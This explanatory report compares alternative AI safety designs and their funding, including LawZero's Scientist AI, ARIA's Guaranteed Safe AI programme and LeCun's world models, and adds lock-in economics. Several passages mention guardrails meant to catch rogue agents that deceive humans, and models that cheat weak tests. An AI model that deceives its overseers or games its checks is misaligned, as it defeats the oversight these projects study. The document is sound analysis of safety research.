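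Bengio described two lines of experiment to Wiblin. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, it would fine-tune open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. This approach gives up the mathematical guarantee but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. Of the two, the first could settle the capability dispute, at least at small scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

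### Guaranteed Safe AI

A Scientist AI guardrail estimates the risk of an action, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI requires a proof of safety, or at least a proven upper limit on the risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and it has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model, and another program can check the certificate.

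A learned controller for a hot-water tank gives a small example:

- **World model:** in each minute, the water warms by 1 to 2 degrees if the heater is on and cools by 0.5 to 1 degree if it is off.
- **Safety specification:** the water must never exceed 80 degrees.
- **Verifier:** it checks that the controller always switches the heater off at 78 degrees or above.

One more minute of heating cannot take the water past 80 degrees if it is below 78. From 78 to 80 degrees, the heater is off and the water cools. A tank that starts at 80 degrees or less therefore provably never goes above 80. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can prove what it does at 78 degrees and above.

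If the heater's switch can stick, the result becomes a probability. Suppose the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of sticking each minute, and a stuck heater always overheats the tank. Adding up the risk over the 525,600 minutes in a year gives an upper limit of about 53% on the chance of overheating. To bring that limit below one in 1,000, the switch would have to stick less than about twice in a billion minutes. A guarantee is only useful if somebody has measured such rates accurately.

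Andrew Dickson raised the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs about AI systems in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods, because nobody can model or measure the world in enough detail. If a blocked pipe makes the water heat by 5 degrees a minute, the tank boils over even though its proof is still valid as mathematics. The problem gets worse as specifications become more ambitious. Proving that an AI system will not cause a pandemic would require a model of human biology and of how people respond to what the system tells them.

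Supporters answer that many useful domains are narrow enough. Engineers already have good models of aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, and can build in generous margins for what they do not know. They can also watch for behaviour that the world model rules out and hand control to a simple backup when it occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept less than perfection in some parts. Their world models range from learned simulators to models with a formal link to basic physics, and their verification methods range from testing to full proof. The reply is convincing for a power station but much less so for a general assistant that talks to the public, the product on which the frontier labs mostly depend.

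In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked 45 neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved that some of the networks had certain safety properties and found inputs on which others violated them. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

Software verification has advanced further, because it only requires a model of the computer the program runs on. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On a separate test of proof-writing in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so the 2025 figures are almost certainly out of date. However, a benchmark specification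 is a much easier starting point than "do no harm", and a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the program should be run.

The labs' own models wrote those programs and proofs, so Guaranteed Safe AI can benefit from progress on today's large models more directly than a Scientist AI trained from scratch can.

### Brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes works on how to make brain-like AGI safe, though he does not want anyone to rush into building it. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything during life, chiefly the cortex, and a part that evolution largely fixed in advance, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The fixed part supplies rewards, such as relief from pain, pleasure in food and concern for what other people feel. Byrnes thinks engineers may one day build AGI on the same plan, with a powerful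 learner and a reward function that they write themselves. If they copy the learner but leave out the social rewards, he expects a capable system with no concern for people. He is therefore trying to identify the circuits that make people kind or eager for approval. By 2024 he had proposed candidate mechanisms, but these are hypotheses about the brain that he has not turned into a trained system. The programme began as safety work, and it prepares for a possible shift to brain-like AGI rather than offering a safer alternative to today's models.

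### Planning with learned world models

Yann LeCun's programme began as an attempt to build more capable machines. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns how the world works mostly by watching it, and then plans. One network turns what the system sees into a compact description. Another predicts how that description will change after each possible action. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If three plans would leave a robot's hand 4, 1 and 2 centimetres from a cup, the system takes the first step of the second plan, observes the result and plans again.

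LeCun also argues for his design on safety grounds. Engineers could build fixed limits into the cost function, such as a large penalty for moving fast near a person, and the system could act only by minimising that function. People could then inspect its goals, which they cannot easily do with a model shaped by reinforcement learning. But the system is an agent by design, so its safety depends on whether the cost function captures what people want. A planner that searches hard will also find plans that look good only because the learned world model is wrong about them. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, LeCun does not regard today's AI as a catastrophic risk, so avoiding catastrophe is not his reason for the design.

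Unlike Scientist AI, the programme has produced a trained system. At Meta, where LeCun then worked, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The system planned the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and placed them correctly in 65% to 80% of attempts, a good result for so little robot data.

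### How far each is from the frontier

| Programme | Began as safety work | Largest relevant result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Yes | A theorem, with no published trained predictor | A frontier-scale training run, and evidence that the method works at small scale |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Yes | Safety properties of 300-neuron networks, and verified programs for 27–82% of benchmark tasks in 2025 | World models and specifications for open-ended tasks |
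| Brain-like AGI safety | Yes | Hypotheses about brain circuits | No system |
| LeCun's world models | No | A model with about 1.2 billion weights that controls robot arms | General reasoning and language |

These gaps differ in kind. GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, has about 13 million times as many weights as a 13,000-weight network, but Guaranteed Safe AI does not need a proof about the large model. It can let an untrusted model propose a program or a control plan and then check the proposal. How widely this approach applies depends on how much of the world people can specify. V-JEPA 2 does a different job from a chatbot, so its weight count is a poor measure of the distance between them.

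Scientist AI has to come closest to the frontier, because its first intended use is to judge frontier agents. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He told Wiblin that a true frontier-scale model would cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI's estimated sixfold yearly fall in computing needs would reduce that cost over time. But the estimate comes from ordinary language models, and nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to a system with a different training objective. Meanwhile, the agents that the guardrail has to judge would keep improving.

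## Who pays for research on alternatives, and on what terms?

Bengio estimates that a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars, and frontier labs spend their billions on the dominant approach. People who want to build something else therefore depend on donors, governments or investors. These funders differ in how much they give and for how long, whether they also supply chips, and what they expect in return.

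### LawZero's first money

LawZero opened in June 2025 with about US$30 million in donations and 15 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Bengio said the money would last about 18 months. The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences (a research charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt), Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving).

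LawZero (2025) said it chose a non-profit form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, which could compromise safety.

At LawZero's launch, Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade "either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for training at frontier scale, according to TRT World. He did not expect the first donations to pay for a finished system. By August 2025 the total had passed US$35 million, helped by a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation for new benchmarks and algorithms, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

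### Canada and Germany step in

In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The same month, Canada and Germany agreed to cooperate more closely on AI. Their stated aims were to strengthen sovereign capabilities, reduce strategic dependencies and shape global standards (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*).

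On 16 September Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, about three months before its launch money was due to run out. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converts to more than C$160 million. The two shares add up to slightly more than C$300 million, perhaps only because of rounding or exchange rates.

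LawZero (2026) described the funding as "up to" C$300 million and announced no payment schedule, milestones or end date, so the Canadian technology site BetaKit overstated it by writing that LawZero had "secured" that amount. Later payments could depend on results, on each year's government budget, or on how much LawZero manages to spend. A research group planning a training run three years ahead would need to know which.

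By a rough calculation, the full C$300 million would support 100 people for just under three years, or 300 people for about one. LawZero grew from 15 people to about 40 in its first year. If it averaged 27 and spent its US$30 million at the planned US$20 million a year, each person cost about US$740,000 a year, including computing. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about US$215 million. Heavier use of computing would make the money run out sooner. The commitment could therefore pay for a serious test of the method at moderate scale, but a frontier run would still need another funder.

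### What the governments get

Along with its funding, LawZero will have dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero has an advantage over OpenAI's Superalignment team because it has no chatbot that needs the same chips. The Superalignment team had to request chips every quarter from a company that also wanted them for products.

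The governments also benefit, since the infrastructure will be in Canada and LawZero will open an office in Berlin. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned good jobs, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, mentioned technological sovereignty. All three also mentioned safety, and Wildberger praised the design because the system would have no goals of its own. A government that wanted only sovereignty could have paid a company that trains ordinary language models instead.

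Canada has done that as well. The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* reports C$240 million of federal financing for Cohere, a Toronto company that sells conventional language models. That is 1.6 times Canada's share of the LawZero commitment, though it covered only a third of the cost of Cohere's project. The comparison is unfair to LawZero in one respect, because Cohere already had a product and customers.

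The governments also committed the money before seeing the demonstration Bengio had planned to show them. At that point, LawZero had published a theorem but no trained predictor. The governments were relying on Bengio's reputation and his argument, and they wanted an advanced AI project at home. Such funding can support a rival design before it has a working demonstration, but it could weaken if ministers change or if another project offers more visible sovereignty for the same money.

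### Who protects the mission?

LawZero wanted to be insulated from governments, but two governments have now promised most of its money. If their full C$300 million arrives, it will make up about 85% of LawZero's funding with a published amount, assuming donations of US$35 million. The board is LawZero's main protection against government influence.

In January 2026, LawZero (2026) named six directors: Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Montreal institute where LawZero began; and Bengio. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, has since joined LawZero's governing bodies.

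The board and the council are responsible for keeping LawZero true to its mission of developing AI as a global public good, and their priorities for 2026 also included fundraising and computing strategy. The people who would have to refuse a government's unwelcome request are therefore also responsible for getting its money. Most charities face this conflict, but unlike LawZero, most don't get the bulk of their income from two funders. A dispute could easily arise over whether to share a good guardrail with every country. Sharing it would fit the phrase "global public good" better than "on Canadian terms".

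LawZero still faces commercial pressure, although it is a non-profit. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it is developing "sellable products", beginning with a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, hopes to work with companies such as Cohere to build the method into their systems, and thinks LawZero might eventually have a new model of its own. Sam Ramadori, the executive director, said the staff would open champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

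That would be an unusual attitude for a company, and it is probably sincere. Still, the guardrail for today's agents is the part of the plan that customers can use soonest, and the part that Bengio's safety theorem doesn't cover. If sales become important to LawZero's budget, the long-term predictor will have to compete with the guardrail for staff.

### ARIA's £18 million call

The clearest account of a public funder changing its mind comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to contain a powerful AI system and release only narrower products that came with proofs of safety.

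In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning part of the plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme, to founders who wanted to develop "an alternative R&D pathway toward safe and transformative AI". The money would run for two years, and the terms were strict:

- The host had to be a non-profit based in Britain. For-profit companies could not apply directly, although an AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board.
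- The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about the technology served humanity.
- Applicants needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.
- The work had to take place in a secure environment, to prevent leaks of model weights or important ideas.
- The team would report against technical milestones and file brief quarterly reports on progress and costs.

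ARIA cared a great deal about how the institution would be set up. Its application form allowed up to ten pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Bidders had to explain how they would stop future profits from compromising the mission, make the non-profit structure as hard to change as possible, and keep inventions from passing to another company through a spin-off or an exclusive licence. These are reasonable questions given what happened at OpenAI, which began as a non-profit research lab. In a smaller first phase, ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids.

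Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before then, ARIA stopped the competition.

### Why ARIA stopped

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, describes how it happened. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

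The frontier labs' ordinary models had improved fast enough to make the alternative look like a poor use of £18 million. As far as Dalrymple's account goes, the labs had not lobbied ARIA or paid it. His forecast has some support, because language models had quickly been getting better at writing proofs.

But the award was meant to provide two things, and better models from the labs could supply only one of them, the skill at writing proofs. The other was a British non-profit with tight security and a board bound to the public interest, which took up 40 of the 50 pages. If the non-profit was worth £18 million in June, faster progress at the labs made the need for it more urgent by September.

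Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through a verified "gatekeeper", but she judged that timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA's public page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says more bluntly that progress had falsified the hypothesis that risky, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only if dangerous abilities have to pass through it. Once anyone can use a strong model through a chat window, a safer route for some of its output helps the people who choose that route but does little about those who don't.

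### What ARIA pays for now

ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools, which help people and AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of awards for physical systems but let the existing projects finish, including one on drug supply chains. Cybersecurity became the main application. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems depend on.

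The new terms suit a different kind of applicant. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams from companies, universities and non-profits can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews bids every quarter. It may fund nobody in a given quarter, and may pause or close the call early. Winners work in eight-week sprints, after which a separate team attacks what they have built. These sprints suit a team hardening a piece of software, but they are too short to found a research institute on.

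The money still supports Guaranteed Safe AI, because the safety claim still rests on a checked proof, but it no longer pays anyone to build the AI system. The model that writes the code and the proof will usually come from a frontier lab. ARIA plans to release its tools openly, and Dalrymple expects the labs to benefit by using them as training tasks, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He calls this a win for both sides, and it may well be one for software safety, but British public money for an alternative to the labs' models will also help improve those models.

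### Philanthropists and public research calls

Most donors who support alternatives also support research on current models. The July 2026 count of conference papers found Open Philanthropy credited in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers. The next most frequently credited funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. These numbers do not measure money, because a credit could stand for a salary or a small travel grant. The search also missed some credits, but the twelve-to-one gap is too large to be explained by that.

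Around 600 of the papers had a link to at least one safety organisation or funder on the count's list, and Open Philanthropy appears in 120 of those, about a fifth. When one funder is this prominent, its view of which directions are promising matters more than the views of the next dozen funders combined. Open Philanthropy could still support a good deal of unconventional work, but counting papers is a poor way to find it. If its 120 papers had the same mix of topics as the rest, only one or two would be on agent foundations.

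Its open call in early 2025 offered about US$40 million across 21 research areas. Most concerned the behaviour or inner workings of large language models, but one covered more transparent architectures, a step 4 change on the five-step scale. Researchers could also propose ideas outside the list, though reviewers who had just described 21 areas they wanted to fund would probably have been harder to persuade.

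Schmidt Sciences has a similar funding pattern. It gave money to LawZero, and in early 2025 it also announced US$10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, mainly to test and understand existing kinds of model. The British government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering free cloud computing and grants of up to £1 million. The project's research agenda includes complexity theory and game theory, but much of it concerns how to train and supervise systems like today's.

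Donors fund alternatives mostly by backing an institution with a famous founder, and fund refinement through many small grants. This makes it hard for someone with a new design and no reputation to get enough money. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars covers a year of interpretability research on a released model, but not a team, a training run and enough time for one failed attempt.

### Investors

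Private investors have put far more money into new designs than donors or governments have, though mostly for reasons other than safety.

Safe Superintelligence is the exception in its aims. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led Superalignment, founded it in June 2024 and promised that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised US$1 billion that year and another US$2 billion in 2025, at a reported valuation of US$32 billion. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, reportedly invested, and the company trains on Google's chips. It has published no description of its method, so outsiders cannot place it on the five-step scale and have only Sutskever's word and the company's business plan to support its safety claim.

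In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier than planned, because superintelligence could take a long time and people benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. He did not mention his investors, but they also have reason to want a product. Someone who invested at a valuation of US$32 billion and hopes for a tenfold return needs the company to be worth US$320 billion, and few companies reach that without selling something to a great many people. Richer companies can also hire away the leaders of investor-funded ones. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, after Sutskever refused, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

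LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about US$1 billion in March 2026 to build learned world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that, unlike a typical start-up, it would not have a product within months, so its investors have been told to expect a wait. They are paying for a system that might beat language models at dealing with the physical world. Any safety benefit LeCun sees in the system's fixed limits would be a by-product.

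Adaption Labs, founded by Sara Hooker, a former research head at Cohere, raised US$50 million around the same time. It aims to build models that keep adapting efficiently as people use them, instead of growing ever larger. This departure from the dominant approach could make safety work harder, because testers examine a model at one moment, and a model that keeps learning from its users will gradually become different from the version they tested.

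These three companies suggest that pressure for a product does return, but slowly, and that an investor will sometimes wait longer than a government programme. ARIA's award would have ended after two years. But investors will want the new design to be more capable or cheaper than the old one, and a predictor that sometimes returns no answer is hard to sell on those terms.

### The sums beside one lab's bill

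Anthropic's IPO filing lists US$8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026, or about US$49 million a day. The table converts each sum into days of spending at that rate, using US$1.33 to the pound.

| Payer and recipient | Amount | Length | What the payer asks | Days of Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to LawZero, at launch | US$30 million | About 18 months | Research on safe-by-design AI | 0.6 |
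| Canada and Germany to LawZero | Up to C$300 million | No announced end date | Computing in Canada, an office in Berlin | 4.3 |
| ARIA's award for machine learning, never made | £18 million | Two years | A secure British non-profit with 20% outside money | 0.5 |
| Investors in Safe Superintelligence | US$3 billion | Until a sale or listing | A share of a very valuable company | 61 |
| Investors in LeCun's company | US$1.03 billion | Until a sale or listing | The same | 21 |

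Much of Anthropic's bill pays for answering customers, so its spending on safety research is a closer comparison. If half of the bill were for research, the 6% share that the company reported for safety would be about US$270 million in six months. That would be more than Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total, and nearly all of it would go to work on Anthropic's own models.

The gap matters less for some projects than for others. A theorem requires almost no spending on compute, and a proof about a firewall costs little. Only a design that must match frontier models in general ability, such as a guardrail for frontier agents, needs at least as much money as the last two rows show.

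### How labs shape research they do not pay for

Labs influence outside researchers most by making some kinds of research cheaper. A lab that gives an academic free credits to query its model removes the main expense of a study on jailbreaks. There is no such discount for training a different kind of model. If an ordinary small training run costs a graduate student US$200, training a sparse network like OpenAI's to the same ability would cost US$20,000 to US$200,000. Cost alone could lead the student to study jailbreaks, even if they have no opinion about the best route to safe AI.

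Free credits also limit researchers to sending prompts. Those who need to examine or retrain a model use downloadable ones, so they still work with transformers that companies trained.

Fellowships reach people earlier. In the conference count, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation, including the frontier labs. It is an independent programme that pairs newcomers for a few months with experienced mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. Mentors naturally suggest problems they understand, and fellows need a result before the programme ends, so both have good reasons to work on existing models.

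Established researchers pick up the same habits through joint papers, which make up most of Google DeepMind's safety papers in the conference count. The outside authors gain expertise and sometimes access that they could not buy, and the lab gets a say in the research question in return for a few people's time.

Hiring strengthens these effects, because labs pay far more than universities and employ many of the people who would otherwise supervise students. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at a lab in three years will write the kind of papers its staff read. Some labs now also contribute to public funds. OpenAI gave about US$7.5 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project in early 2026, and Anthropic was among the project's original partners. This arrangement is better than most because independent reviewers choose the grants and the researchers have no obligations to the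 companies, but a company is still helping to fund the search for faults in its own approach.

LawZero depends less on AI labs than a university group does, because it will have its own chips and does not need a lab's permission to publish. But Bengio said at its launch that it would use open-source models to train its system, and its first guardrail will be a fine-tuned version of another organization's model.

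## What conditions keep a rival design alive?

Money from donors, two governments and a few investors sustains alternative designs, though it is far less than frontier labs spend on ordinary models. Nuclear engineers, chip designers and biologists have also seen an established approach compete with rivals. Economists who have studied why the established approach so often wins call the outcome lock-in, meaning that a technology stays dominant because past investment in it makes each rival look worse.

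### How a funder gets locked in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) examines technologies that improve as more people adopt them. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals had rejected the idea over six years because increasing returns seemed rare and esoteric.

Suppose design A is worth 10 today and gains 1 for each unit of money invested in it, while design B is worth 8 and gains 2.

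| Units invested in the design | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 28 |

A funder who always backs the better-looking design gives the first unit to A. That makes A worth 11, so A gets the second unit as well. After ten units A is worth 20 and B, which nobody has tried, is still worth 8. Ten units spent on B instead would have made it worth 28.

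Waiting makes it more expensive to change course. Suppose each unit spent returns whatever the design is worth at that moment. A funder who chose B at the start would earn 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 from the first five units. That total of 60 equals what A would have earned, and B would be ahead from then on. A funder who switches to B after ten units in A needs 25 more units to break even with staying in A. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows that a subsidy for B has to close the whole gap between the two designs, so a small one would not help. The gap grows from 2 to 12 over the first ten units spent on A.

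Arthur's full model has many adopters of two types, one of which naturally prefers A and the other B. If the preference is worth *m* and each earlier adoption adds *r* to a technology's value, adopters give up the technology they prefer once the other leads by more than *m*/*r* adoptions, or three if *m* = 3 and *r* = 1. When the two types arrive in random order, the lead wanders like a run of coin tosses until it passes three in one direction, and everyone then chooses the leader. The winner depends on who arrived early, and it need not be the technology that would have been better in the long run.

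Returns can rise because engineers learn from each version they build and because users gain from sharing a standard. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit when neighbouring lines use the same track gauge. Transformers benefit from both, because thousands of engineers know how to train them and share the software for doing so.

### Is lock-in a mistake?

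Liebowitz and Margolis, the theory's main critics, argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that lock-in is a correctable error only if somebody knew better at the time. In Arthur's example, A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B is worth 4, but on one reading B is better for everybody once more than 30 people have adopted it. If adopters know this and expect a large market, they will choose B. If nobody knows it, choosing A is reasonable. If only B's owner knows it, the owner can pay early adopters to accept their losses and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450.

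They also dispute a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS videotape over Betamax. VHS's larger cassette gave a longer recording time at any given picture quality, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games.

By this standard the labs have made no obvious mistake, since nobody knows whether Scientist AI or any other alternative would turn out better. But relying on a far-sighted owner works better for more capable designs than for safer ones. If LeCun's world models prove more capable than language models, his investors will profit. A design that is less likely to cause a catastrophe benefits everybody, including its owner's competitors, but the owner earns only what customers will pay for safety.

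Liebowitz and Margolis describe a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. In the model, people choosing for themselves ignore what their trials would teach others, so they try too few alternatives. Under these assumptions, a public funder has a reason to pay for experiments even without knowing which design is best.

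### How light water won

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Rival designs used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or a graphite moderator with gas or liquid sodium as the coolant.

Cowan (1990) writes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water dominates the market for power reactors although specialists consider it inferior to other technologies. He attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team then adapted a ship's reactor for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which was running in less than four years, according to Physics Today's *Why did the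 US abandon a lead in reactor design*. Cowan argues that light water had become entrenched by the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market.

The US reactor market was open only briefly. Utilities bought all the country's commercial plants between 1963 and 1975. In 1970, 22 reactors were operating and over 50 were under construction, according to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*.

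The safety argument against light water reactors is that their fuel can melt within hours if the cooling water drains away. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat, or 180 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. In a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, the graphite absorbs much of this heat, which gives operators more time, although hot graphite is itself a hazard if air gets in. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

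The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives a different explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American programme, tried heavy-water, sodium-graphite, organic-moderated and fast breeder reactors in experiments and demonstration plants. Light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable, and the commission concentrated on improving them after the rival designs failed in a second round of demonstrations.

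Both accounts fit the results. A design with years of naval money behind it would probably beat newcomers in a demonstration whether or not it was better in principle, just as A beats B in the table at zero units. Telling the two accounts apart would require knowing how much each design improved for the money spent on it, as well as how well it performed in the demonstration.

In AI, as in this history, the first large customers had particular needs. The Navy wanted a reactor for a submarine, and companies wanted models they could sell as chatbots and coding assistants, so neither chose a design mainly because it was easy to control. The history also gives reason to doubt that an accident would prompt a redesign. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with more monitoring of the same kind of model.

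The comparison with reactors is weaker in other ways. A power station runs for decades, while a lab replaces its best model within months, so a rival AI design gets many more chances to enter the market. A rival can also use the dominant design, as Guaranteed Safe AI does by having ordinary language models write its proofs. But engineers built and ran the losing reactors, so the commission had more evidence about sodium cooling than a funder has about Scientist AI.

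### Chips that favour some ideas

The available computers also influence which designs look promising. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which took decades to gain acceptance even though researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors, which handle one instruction after another, did this badly, while graphics chips designed for video games did it well. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

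Specialised AI chips can now cause promising alternative designs to be neglected. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to fix known weaknesses of standard networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for the matrix multiplications that standard networks use. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years, so manufacturers designed for models that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, warning that chips built for transformers could leave text diffusion neglected even if it would be better in the long run.

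Some alternative designs in AI safety are more exposed to this problem than others. Scientist AI would still be a neural network, so today's chips should suit its training. OpenAI's sparse networks are so expensive to train partly because a graphics chip still carries out most of the multiplications by zero. Hooker expected chip makers to support sparsity eventually, because it also makes commercial models smaller. Readable networks like these could then become much cheaper to train, even if no one designed a chip for safety.

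Researchers can also try to influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates demand for them. This is realistic when a design needs a modest change that others also want, but much harder when it needs its own chip. Hooker gives the cautionary example of Thinking Machines, which built an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s and went bankrupt after its initial funding from the American defence research agency ran out.

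### What studies of grants have found

The best numbers on funding come from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in a journal in 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists.

| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) | National Institutes of Health (NIH), standard grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for | A person, who may change direction | A project with defined deliverables |
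| Length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Renewal | A first review that scientists find lax, based on five papers | Unforgiving of failure, and based on a long list of accomplishments |
| If funding ends | Two more years of money while the scientist looks for another source | No such period |

The institute chooses people who are already successful, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators and measured how each group's output changed over time. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their own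 least-cited earlier work.

A paper's chance of reaching the top 1% rose by about two-fifths (1.96 / 1.39), while the share of flops hardly changed. The increase in the number of flops is therefore only weak evidence of risk-taking. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence, because they worked under newer keywords and changed their keywords more after appointment. However, the scientists were not assigned at random, and the institute also gave its investigators more money, prestige and contact with other strong researchers. Azoulay and colleagues could only partly separate these effects from those of the grant's terms.

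The biologist Mario Capecchi's career shows how the terms of a grant can affect research. In 1980 he applied to the NIH for money for three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, on replacing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, the grant would have ended abruptly if he had failed to get strong data in time.

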